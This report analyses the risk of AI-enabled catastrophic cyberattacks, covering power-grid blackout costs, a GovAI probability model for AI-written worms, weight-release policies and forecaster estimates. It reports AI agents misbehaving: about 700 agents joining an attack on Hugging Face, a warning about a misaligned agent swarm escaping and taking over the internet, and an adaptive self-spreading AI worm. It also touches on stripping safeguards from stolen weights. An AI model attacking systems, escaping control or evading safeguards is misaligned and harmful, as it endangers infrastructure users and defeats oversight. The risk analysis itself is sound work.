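Almost every organisation depends on electricity, so a long blackout could cause enormous damage. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), published by the research organisation GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week for an attack to cause $100 billion in damage. That works out at about $140 per person per day.

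A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. It would total about 17 billion person-hours without power. One ten-thousandth of that is 1.7 million person-hours, the equivalent of 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

Van der Merwe considers that attackers could cause such a blackout by physically damaging critical equipment, or by triggering a cascade of failures and then stopping operators from restoring power. He finds no single technical obstacle comparable to the powerful exploit that a worm needs. The main limit appears to be coordinating different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that an attack on the grid would take months of planning, large resources and a broad range of expertise.

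When an attack must succeed at many sites, modest gains in reliability at each site could make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. In an invented example, attackers must disable at least 50 of 60 sites, and the attempts are independent. The whole attack has a 1.4% chance of success if each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, a 32% chance if each succeeds 80% of the time, and a 97% chance if each succeeds 90% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since the first few could alert defenders at all the other sites.

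AI agents might make it easier to run many intrusions at once. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they attacked a single company and did not have to disable physical equipment. GovAI argues that AI that could help low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside wartime. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it.

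Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests that they may be more useful for setting capability thresholds. At $140 per person per day, a week-long blackout affecting 10 million people would cause about $10 billion in damage. In a smaller scenario from Murray and colleagues' study, a state cuts off power to about a million customers, hoping to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. If each customer represents 2.5 people, that blackout would have to last about four weeks to cost $10 billion at the same daily rate.

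Evidence from real attacks is reassuring but limited. Johansmeyer found only eight cases of sabotage or data destruction against energy infrastructure among 873 state-linked incidents from 2005 to 2023. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. In December 2025, attackers disrupted communications at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to Newswire.

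Attacks on many small generators may become more common as grids change. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) points out that when solar panels and batteries are spread across the country, an attacker must disrupt more targets to cause a blackout, but these devices also bring new vulnerabilities.

Accidents show that a grid can fail quickly without an attack on hundreds of sites. In April 2025, excessive voltage set off a chain of generator failures in Spain and Portugal, and the system collapsed within seconds, according to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. Operators restored most of the supply within a day. To cause a week-long blackout, an attacker would have to start the collapse and also prevent such a quick recovery.

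### The Lloyd's blackout scenario

The best-known estimate for a grid attack is much higher than van der Merwe's. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagined malware that damages 50 of almost 700 generators in the eastern United States. According to Fortune (2015), the blackout would affect 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. The estimated economic cost ranged from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

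Johansmeyer compares this with the blackout of 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost less than $10 billion. He finds it hard to see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply the cost by more than 24. But his comparison doesn't account for how long the power was out. Most people had power again within two days in 2003, while Lloyd's assumed that some areas would be without it for weeks.

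The 2003 blackout cost under $200 per person. Van der Merwe's week-long blackout would cost about $1,000 per person, and the Lloyd's scenarios would cost between $2,600 and $11,000. Van der Merwe's figure is consistent with the daily cost in 2003, but the higher Lloyd's figures depend on both a longer blackout and lasting harm to the economy. In the middle Lloyd's scenario, direct losses are $130 billion, and lost output over the following five years brings the total to $544 billion.

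Fortune also reported that Lloyd's gave the scenario a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200 years. Analysts should be careful about treating this as a 0.5% yearly probability. *Integrated Infrastructure* (2020), a later study of a British blackout by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, explains that the centre develops such scenarios to help businesses prepare and that they are not forecasts.

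Estimated losses are much lower in smaller scenarios. UK Construction Media's *Power outtage trivial compared to directed cyberattack* describes a study of attacks on London's electricity network, which estimated a GDP loss of £20.6 million if four substations were attacked and £111.4 million if fourteen were. Even the larger loss is less than 2% of the $10 billion threshold.

### Why estimates of one event differ

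People can agree on everything that happened in an attack and still disagree severalfold about its cost. Suppose an attack stops work at a group of firms, which together lose $12 billion in sales but save $6 billion on materials. Society loses only half of the remaining $6 billion, because some customers buy later or from rivals. The firms spend $2 billion on recovery, other businesses lose $4 billion in output, and 100 people die.

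| What the analyst counts | Damage |
|---|---|
| Lost sales | $12 billion |
| Lost output (sales minus unused materials) | $6 billion |
| Lost output that nobody makes up | $3 billion |
| Lost output that nobody makes up, and recovery | $5 billion |
| All of the above, and other businesses' losses | $9 billion |
| All of the above, and deaths at $10 million each | $10 billion |

Only the first and last totals reach the threshold for a large attack. Adding up lost sales is especially misleading in a supply chain. If a carmaker can't get parts, the price of the cars it doesn't sell already includes those parts, so adding the parts maker's lost sales counts the parts twice. Counting ransoms is similarly misleading, because the criminal gains what the victim loses. Halstead and Righetti also point out that a dollar lost in Ukraine does more harm than a dollar lost in a richer country, which a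 total in dollars doesn't show.

Deaths can change the result just as much. US agencies count each death as a loss of more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At $10 million each, 1,000 deaths would count as $10 billion in damage even if no business lost anything. Halstead and Righetti leave deaths out, while the Lloyd's blackout scenario includes a rise in deaths as health and safety systems fail. Estimates should list deaths separately so readers can add them at whatever value they choose.

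People's reactions to an attack are harder to predict. Johansmeyer cites an estimate that civil unrest caused up to 80% of the economic damage from the 1977 New York blackout. A similar blackout in 1965 led to no unrest.

### Mapping dependencies and measuring recovery

To estimate how far an attack could spread, researchers need to know which organisations use the same software, cloud services and suppliers. A map of these dependencies could show how many hospitals, banks or utilities rely on each widely used product, and what share of them could keep working without it for a day or a week. Businesses might not want to share this information, and a detailed map would help attackers choose targets. Regulators could keep the details secret and publish only totals for each sector.

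Companies could measure recovery by rebuilding copies of their main systems from backups while their normal network is switched off. CISA already runs a national exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends involving more businesses in such exercises. It also warns that CISA has no clear authority to direct other government bodies in a crisis, and that an attack could disrupt the communications these bodies would need.

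Exercises should involve many organisations at once, because they may all need the same specialists. If 1,000 firms share 100 recovery teams and each repair takes a week, the last firms recover after ten weeks. An exercise at a single firm would suggest that recovery takes one week. A shortage of recovery teams could make damage grow faster than the number of victims, whereas Halstead and Righetti argue that it may grow more slowly.

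Researchers can study accidents as well as attacks to learn about losses, since a firm without power or cloud services loses much the same business whatever the cause. After every major outage, they could compare affected firms with similar unaffected ones, as Crosignani and colleagues did for NotPetya. They should follow the firms for at least a year to find out how many lost sales were only delayed, and check whether rivals gained the rest.

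## Combining the parts: a risk model of AI-enabled worms

A risk estimate combines the damage an attack would do with the chance of the attack. Halstead and Righetti, of GovAI, made one for worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They conclude that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write very powerful exploits, such worms would add billions of dollars a year to expected damage. They published their inputs and formulas, so anyone can check how much the result depends on each assumption. It depends heavily on how many people would be able to attack and whether AI would also help them build the rest of the worm, and the model handles both loosely.

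### The question and its condition

Halstead and Righetti define an elite exploit as one that works on more than ten million systems, needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, and gives at least administrator-level control of the machine. WannaCry and NotPetya both used elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed.

The model focuses on elite exploits because most would-be attackers seem to lack them. The agency's analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit behind WannaCry, whereas software that encrypts or wipes a victim's files now sells for about $1,000. Brokers pay $1–7 million for an elite exploit, and that price would fall sharply if thousands of lone hackers could write one. In a preliminary count, made with an AI model and not checked by outsiders, Halstead and Righetti found about four elite exploits in known attacks from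 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. The developers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning security researcher.

Building a worm is not trivial even with a ready-made exploit, and North Korea's hackers made serious errors in WannaCry. But a month after the 2017 leak, an unknown developer released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools and that some observers thought was more complex than WannaCry. It did not damage data, and its developer shut it down after press coverage. Nobody knows how skilled that developer was, so the case shows only that someone could build a complex worm quickly once the exploits were public.

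The estimate depends on a hypothetical test result. Respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 finding that access to the best AI models enables 25% of individual professional hackers (class TA2) to find a suitable flaw and write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. This precise condition makes the answers comparable, because each person would interpret "AI that is good at hacking" differently. It also links the estimate to something researchers could measure. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had already worked on converting capability tests into risk assessments in another field.

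### The formulas, with invented numbers

The model has four steps:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

P(attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

expected damage = P(attack) × damage

marginal risk = expected damage with the AI capability − expected damage without it

Capability is the chance that a member of class i could write the exploit and build the rest of the worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release the worm if able to. The table shows the first two steps applied to five invented sets of figures, before and after AI raises TA2's capability from 1% to 25%.

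| Class | Capability before | Willingness | Chance of attack before | Chance of attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyists | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2, individual professionals | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 20% |
| TA3, organised groups | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| TA4, states such as North Korea | 40% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| TA5, the most capable states | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| At least one class | | | 11.3% | 28.5% |

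If an attack causes $20 billion in damage, expected damage rises from $2.3 billion to $5.7 billion a year, so the marginal risk is $3.4 billion a year. Adding the chances in the last column would give 31%, which is too high because it counts twice any year in which two classes attack.

### The inputs from the survey

Halstead and Righetti estimated the real inputs themselves and also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 8 cybersecurity experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

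The estimates of capability and willingness come from the second wave and cover a full year. The next table multiplies the median answers for the baseline, in which AI does not improve further. Halstead and Righetti instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew values from the whole range of answers, so their totals may differ from those in the table.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
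|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | About 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2 | Under 0.1% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| TA3 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| TA4 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| TA5 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one class | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

Halstead and Righetti find that the three sets of estimates usually agree to within a factor of ten, which is still a wide range. The totals in the table differ by a factor of nine. The groups also disagree about who would attack. The experts attribute most of the risk to the most capable states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to organised groups and states like North Korea. A government would focus on deterring its rivals if it believed the experts, but would also put a lot into policing if it believed the superforecasters. There were only four experts, so a single changed answer could move their median considerably.

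### Direct estimates of the same risk

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the risk without splitting it into parts. The median expert estimated that, if the condition held, there was a 41% chance of at least one data-damaging worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster's estimate was 15%, three times the baseline. These figures imply baselines of about 12% for experts and 5% for superforecasters. For comparison, NotPetya, if it did cost $10 billion, was the only such worm from 2009 to 2025, a rate of about 6% a year.

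Halstead and Righetti converted these baselines into expected damage by assuming that such a worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. They estimated $2.4 billion a year from the experts' baseline (90% interval $0.5–12 billion) and $1 billion from the superforecasters' ($0.1–7.8 billion), which works out to roughly $20 billion per attack. At that cost, meeting the condition would add about $6 billion a year on the experts' figures and $2 billion on the superforecasters'. Both increases fall within the risk model's range of $1–10 billion a year.

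The two methods agree less well on probability. The inputs in the table imply a 38% or 26% baseline chance of a worm attack, against direct estimates of 12% and 5%. The gap is partly because the model also counts worms that cost less than $10 billion. Its simulations use a damage range of $1–150 billion. If that is a 90% interval and damage follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 55% of worms would cost more than $10 billion. Counting only those worms would lower the model's figures to 21% and 14%, still well above the direct estimates. The change in respondents may explain some of the rest. Anthropic also announced the Chinese espionage campaign between the two waves, which may have raised people's estimates.

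Respondents also gave probabilities for different amounts of total worm damage in 2026. The researchers calculated each person's average damage estimate from these probabilities and let them adjust it. The condition raised the median expert's estimate from $15 billion to $67 billion a year and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion.

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible. They are about ten times the average since 2009, which was roughly $1 billion a year. Smaller worms probably can't account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially and a few very large ones should therefore cause most of the damage.

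The respondents' other answers also suggest that these baselines are too high. If a worm that does at least $10 billion in damage has a 5% chance of happening each year, and such worms cause nearly all of the expected $10 billion in annual damage, each would have to cost about $200 billion on average, more than the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti take as a rough upper limit. The experts' figures imply about $130 billion per attack, which is close to that limit.

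The cause may be the very small probabilities that forecasters gave to enormous losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the average within that range is $3 trillion, this answer adds $3 billion a year to the expected loss, several times the historical average for all worms. An answer of 0.01% would add only $0.3 billion, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

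The historical average is only a rough check. A $100 billion worm with a 5% chance of occurring each year would add $5 billion to expected annual damage, yet 17 years would pass without one 42% of the time. The true baseline could therefore be several times the historical average, although $10–15 billion a year still looks high.

### What the condition would change for lone hackers

The direct estimates roughly triple under the condition, but the model's own inputs may not produce such a rise. Suppose 25% of TA2 hackers can write an elite exploit and nothing else changes. The authors put the chance that such a hacker could do the other work at 8%, and the chance that at least one would be willing at 85%. The chance of an attack from this class is then 25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%, and the authors' total rises only from 4.2% to 5.8%. Even if every organised group and state could also write elite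 exploits, the total would be just under 10%.

If AI did the other work as well, the chance of an attack by TA2 would be 25% × 85%, or 21%, and the total would be about 25%. The condition could therefore multiply the risk by 1.4 or by 6, depending on whether AI also helps with the other work, which is not part of the condition. Halstead and Righetti think an AI model that can write elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, since both may depend on general coding ability. They acknowledge that whether this is true has important implications for expected damage. Researchers could test it separately by giving hackers an exploit for an isolated test network and measuring how much AI helps with the remaining work.

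Another problem is that the model treats a capability of 25% as a one-in-four chance that the whole class is able, because it assumes that all members of a class are equally capable. But the condition is that a quarter of the people are able. If each hacker decides independently, an 85% chance of at least one willing hacker means an average of 1.9 willing hackers. If each of them has a 25% chance of being able, and AI does the rest of the work, the chance that at least one hacker is both willing and able is 38%, compared with 21% in the model.

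The error grows with willingness. At the superforecasters' median of 99% for TA2, the average number of willing hackers is 4.6, and the chance that at least one is able is 68% instead of 25%. A separate term for the number of attackers would remove this error.

### Links between the inputs

The formula also treats the five classes as independent, although a single leak gave North Korea and Russia the same exploit in 2017. This assumption has a limited effect on the chance of at least one attack. In the invented example, the formula puts that chance at 28.5% after AI's help. Whatever the links between classes, it must be between 20%, the figure for TA2 alone, and 31%, the sum for all classes. Links between classes have a larger effect on the chance of several attacks in one year, which the model doesn't calculate.

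Links between the type of attacker and the damage matter more, because the model uses the same damage range for every class of attacker. Some respondents thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident. But these attackers' worms might also contain more errors and do less damage. Suppose that in the invented example a lone hacker's worm causes $5 billion in damage and any other attacker's causes $20 billion. AI's help to lone hackers would still raise expected damage, but the chance of an attack above $10 billion would stay at 10.6%.

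The authors set the damage range themselves, without asking the respondents, because they saw it as a question of economics more than of cybersecurity. The simulations use a lower limit of $1 billion, but the chapter on damage in the same report gives $10 billion. Under the bell-curve assumption above, raising the limit to $10 billion would increase the median damage from $12 billion to $39 billion and the average by about 40%.

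The model stops at the first attack because the effect on later attacks is hard to predict. Halstead and Righetti add that companies' safety policies aim to prevent sudden disasters that might happen before society can respond. But this choice leaves out more as an attack becomes more likely, because once a first attack is almost certain, further progress in AI can hardly raise its probability but could still raise the number of attacks. The model also assumes that AI gives no help to defenders, so it overstates the risk, though perhaps not by much over a single year, because users would still be slow to install fixes.

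The paper acknowledges many of these limits and presents its figures as guides to the order of magnitude, so neither the 41% nor the 15% should be read as a forecast accurate to within a few percentage points. It argues that unaided intuition is also biased, and that numbers at least help people see where they disagree. That is a fair defence of publishing the estimate.

### Other release policies

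All these results assume the developer publishes the AI model's weights without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti asked the first wave of respondents how two other policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm if the condition held.

Under proprietary access, the developer keeps the weights private and trains the model to refuse requests to find or exploit flaws. The developer's security would stop most individual hackers from stealing the weights. Under early access for defenders, the public at first gets a similarly restricted model, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted one. The developer publishes the weights after four months.

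The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk, but some respondents thought the effect would be small. They expected safeguards to work mainly against hobbyists and lone professionals. Many worried that more capable groups would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, and some thought publishing the weights afterwards would cancel the benefit.

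Safeguards that stop only lone hackers could still be very valuable if lone hackers are the main source of the added risk. In the invented example, such safeguards would bring the chance of an attack from 28.5% back to 11.3%. But they would fail if a criminal group sold lone hackers the exploits they could not get from the model. Project Glasswing also lends some support to the doubts about the head start, because open-source maintainers were slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

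### Whether the condition now holds

The survey closed in January 2026, when AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. Three months later Anthropic previewed Mythos, which was far better at both. One of its exploits, for the operating system FreeBSD, had three of the four features of an elite exploit but affected far fewer than the ten million systems needed for the fourth. Anthropic reported these results itself. Its specialists obtained them with very large computing budgets, so the results don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do with the same model.

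Halstead and Righetti don't think the condition has been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it. The median expert had expected this level of ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates in each case). Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. If AISI's finding that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones also applies to Mythos Preview, an open model that matches it would arrive between August and November 2026.

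An analyst who is unsure whether the condition holds has to average the forecasts for both cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If the condition has a 30% chance of holding, the superforecasters' figures give 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5%, or 8%, and the experts' figures give just over 20%.

A trial could directly measure how many moderately skilled hackers can write an elite exploit with AI. Each participant would get three months and an unrestricted AI model. If 10 out of 40 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 13% to 41%. The organisers would need a comparison group without AI, strict control over the results, and an agreement to report every flaw to the software's maker. The trial would be expensive, but its result would replace one of the risk model's most important guesses.

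### How detailed a model should be

The worm model has only a few inputs for each class of attacker, while SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks on small companies needed about 50 estimates from each expert. Halstead and Righetti prefer fewer parts, partly because a reader can then change one assumption and see how the result changes.

Whether splitting a risk into more parts improves the estimate depends on how the errors in the parts are correlated. Suppose an expert can estimate the total risk to within a factor of ten. Splitting it into four parts, each known to within a factor of two, reduces the error in the total to a factor of four if the errors are independent. If the four estimates are all too high or all too low, the error can reach a factor of 2⁴, or 16, which is worse than the direct estimate. An expert's errors about AI often go in the same direction, so a long list of steps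 can give a false impression of precision.

SaferAI's more detailed version is still useful for showing at which step of an attack AI makes the most difference, which the worm model mostly can't do. The best way to improve the worm model's estimate of the overall probability would be to add one term, the number of willing and able attackers, before dividing the attack into dozens of steps. Direct estimates are also worth keeping as a check because people can account for anything the model omits, although outsiders then can't see how they reached their answers.

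### From worms to any large attack

Even a perfect version of this model would give the probability of only one kind of attack. The model excludes data theft, physical sabotage, and worms that do harm only by clogging networks or taking over machines for later attacks. Expert reviewers also suggested other kinds of worm that might cause comparable damage without an elite exploit.

One of these is a worm that uses AI to adapt after its release. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto announced a prototype that had spread across a test network without human intervention, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). They said such a worm could target any known flaw. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reported that the prototype ran only in an isolated virtual environment and that,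 unlike earlier worms, it can learn. In their preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the researchers say they limited the detail to avoid helping criminals.

Known flaws usually have patches, so this kind of worm would mainly threaten organisations that are slow to install them. The prototype does not show how far such a worm would spread through defended networks. But its risk would have to be added to that of the worms in the model, because the condition about elite exploits would not cover it.

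To estimate the chance of any large attack, an analyst needs a complete list of scenarios. The list would have to include at least worms, attacks on shared suppliers, banks and power grids, and attacks by AI agents that nobody directed. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of that list. If the list is incomplete, the estimate is too low by an unknown amount.

The scenarios also must not overlap. NotPetya first got into companies through M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and then spread by itself. It was both an attack through a supplier and a worm, so an analyst who estimates the two separately could count it twice. One solution is to classify each attack by how it caused most of its damage.

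Finally, the analyst has to allow for causes that the scenarios share. Suppose ten scenarios each have a 2% chance per year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 18%, and the chance of two or more is 1.6%. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 10% chance that attackers can freely use a very capable AI model. Each scenario has an 11% chance in such a year and a 1% chance in any other, so the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one attack falls slightly, to 15%, but the chance of two or more roughly doubles, to 3.4%.

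The shared cause matters most when analysts know it is present. In a year when the model is freely available, the chance of at least one attack in this example is 69%. An analyst who raised only the worm scenario to 11% and left the other nine at 1% would estimate that chance at 19%.

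## Probabilities from experts and forecasters, and how to check them

No risk model covers every kind of large attack, so researchers and forecasting websites also ask people how likely an AI-related disaster is. The answers range from well under 1% to 80%. Much of the difference comes from the questions, which set different damage thresholds, deadlines and roles for AI. Even if everyone answered the same question, it could take more than a century to find out whose answer was most accurate.

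### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The core team came from MIT's FutureTech group and the University of Queensland. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was "to occur from" the risk over the next five years, in MIT FutureTech's wording.

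One of the 24 risks was "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". On average, the experts gave a 21% chance (95% interval: 15% to 28%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by September 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. With cost-effective measures, the average was 12%. If the risk is the same every year, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year.

This 21% covers more than very large cyberattacks. The experts had to give one answer for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons together. Harm counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, killed more than a million people, or led to something like the global collapse of democracy. The question did not require the $100 billion to come from a single attack. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already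 cause more damage than that each year.

Raising the threshold left a gap in the scale. The next level down ended at $10 billion, so an attack that cost $50 billion belonged to neither level. If damage follows a power law with an exponent of 1, 90% of large cyberattacks would fall into this gap.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had no record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The estimates also look high when combined. They were at least 10% for 18 of the risks and more than 5% for the other six. If the risks were independent, there would be at least an 89% chance that one or more of them would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this total, and they warn that the risks are probably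 linked, which would lower it.

Press coverage left out some of these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The article gave the financial threshold only later, and AI could gain such capabilities without causing a catastrophe.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

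Forecasting platforms usually set rules for deciding whether an event has happened. On the public forecasting website Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...* whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The combined forecast of 84 people was 0.5%, and no such disaster happened.

Other questions set much lower thresholds or none that readers can see. Either $10 million of damage or one death was enough for an attack to count as "major" in *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. Only three people answered Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role occur* (2025), and their combined forecast was 19%.

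The way a platform combines forecasts also affects the probability it reports. In another question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed...*, dschwarz and will_aldred asked about thefts through AI cyberattacks before 2025. The median of 63 forecasts was 5%, but the mean was 10%.

The highest figures concern malfunctions. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The median forecast was 75% in early 2025. It later rose to 80%, according to the related questions that Metaculus listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's. The same list gave 40% for a malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. If both figures are right, almost a third of the disasters that pass the lower threshold would also pass the higher one. None of the 24 events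 in Johansmeyer's data cost $200 billion. The two questions had different forecasters, and deaths may account for much of the risk, but 40% still looks high.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, another platform, asked whether an AI-enabled attack attributed to a state would hit infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruits panels of experts and superforecasters. In one such panel, the median probabilities of a $10 billion worm were 41% and 15% if AI met GovAI's condition. The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a far higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from tournaments with thresholds on that scale.

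| Source | What must happen | Deadline | AI's role | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over $100 billion of damage, a million deaths or comparable harm | September 2030 | A tool for cyberattacks or other weapons | 21% |
| dschwarz and will_aldred | Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion | End of 2024 | Widely blamed for the attack | 0.5% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Significant disruption of infrastructure | End of June 2026 | Substantial part in a state's attack | 4% |
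| Metaculus | "Large-scale" attack | End of 2025 | An important cause | 19% |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | End of 2031 | Malfunction | 75% |

### Why 4% and 0.5% cannot be compared

The RAND question and the $1 billion Metaculus question both concern AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure in G20 countries. RAND's forecasters were not necessarily more pessimistic, even though their 4% estimate is eight times the Metaculus figure.

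Suppose a criminal gang uses AI to shut down a country's ports, causing $5 billion of damage. That would count on Metaculus but not for RAND if the gang had no ties to a state. Suppose instead that a government uses AI to cut off a city's power for three hours. That could count for RAND, which generally excluded only disruptions of less than two hours, but it would probably cost far less than $1 billion. A forecaster could therefore give either question the higher probability without contradiction.

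The figures may also cover different lengths of time. RAND's 4% is the last forecast before the question closed, and the Metaculus figure appears to be one too. A forecast of 0.5% implies a risk of 0.3% a year if it covers the question's full 19 months, but about 6% a year if only one month is left.

Metaculus scores forecasts on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty about the right answer earns 100. The community earned 95.1, averaged over the life of the question. A constant forecast of 0.5% would have earned 99.3, so the community's forecast must have been higher earlier. A constant forecast of 3.3% would have earned 95.1.

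An analyst could try to convert that 3.3% to a $10 billion threshold. If the power-law exponent is between 0.6 and 1.5, 3% to 25% of $1 billion attacks reach $10 billion, which gives a probability of 0.1% to 0.8% for the 19 months. That estimate would still leave out worms that mainly halt work at ordinary companies. RAND's figure can't be converted this way because two hours of disruption has no fixed cost.

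### Predictions from insiders and their critics

People at AI companies have made more alarming predictions, but have not attached probabilities to them. In October 2026 Axios reported that many industry insiders believed a major event would happen within 6 to 12 months. The article, republished as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), does not define "major event" or say how many insiders held this view. Executives thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's planning scenarios were "not treated as inevitable".

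The prediction changed as other outlets repeated it. Axios wrote that the insiders believed an event "will occur", while NDTV wrote in *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* that it "could occur". Someone who gave the event a 5% chance could say that it "could occur" but would not say that it "will". Entrepreneur, in *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, described the major event as a "large-scale attack".

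Other predictions have no deadline. In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former officials and security experts about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said an unprecedented attack was "assured" but might take one year or five. He set no final date, so his prediction can't be judged wrong until someone chooses one.

The best-known warning comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the agents that attacked Hugging Face and worries that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning is about what AI agents might be able to do, so to get a probability of damage from it, Amodei would also have to estimate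 how likely such a swarm is to exist, escape and attack.

Several security professionals rejected the warning. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how he reached it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that ordinary botnets cost little to run, whereas AI agents need a lot of computing power. Companies can cut off agents that use commercial models, and someone has to pay for the computers that run open ones. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra said that the internet has no central switch and runs on equipment from many manufacturers.

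The critics also disagree with Amodei about what the Hugging Face attack showed. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Misra said that the agents had done what they were trained to do in a badly secured test. If so, better security would make a repeat less likely, whatever the agents' goals.

These are good arguments against a takeover of the entire internet, but a large cyberattack requires much less. At NotPetya's cost per machine, about 590,000 infected computers would be enough. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi made a similar point to CBS News. Someone can therefore consistently think that Amodei's scenario is far-fetched and that a $10 billion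 attack is fairly likely.

Amodei's prediction of 6 to 12 months covers March to September 2027, and the insiders' covers April to October 2027, so neither has been settled yet. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, mentioned a contact who suspected superintelligence, though Mullin was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. A forecasting question about AI-powered attacks needs to name who will decide what role AI played, because rumours spread before investigators finish.

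### How accurate forecasters are

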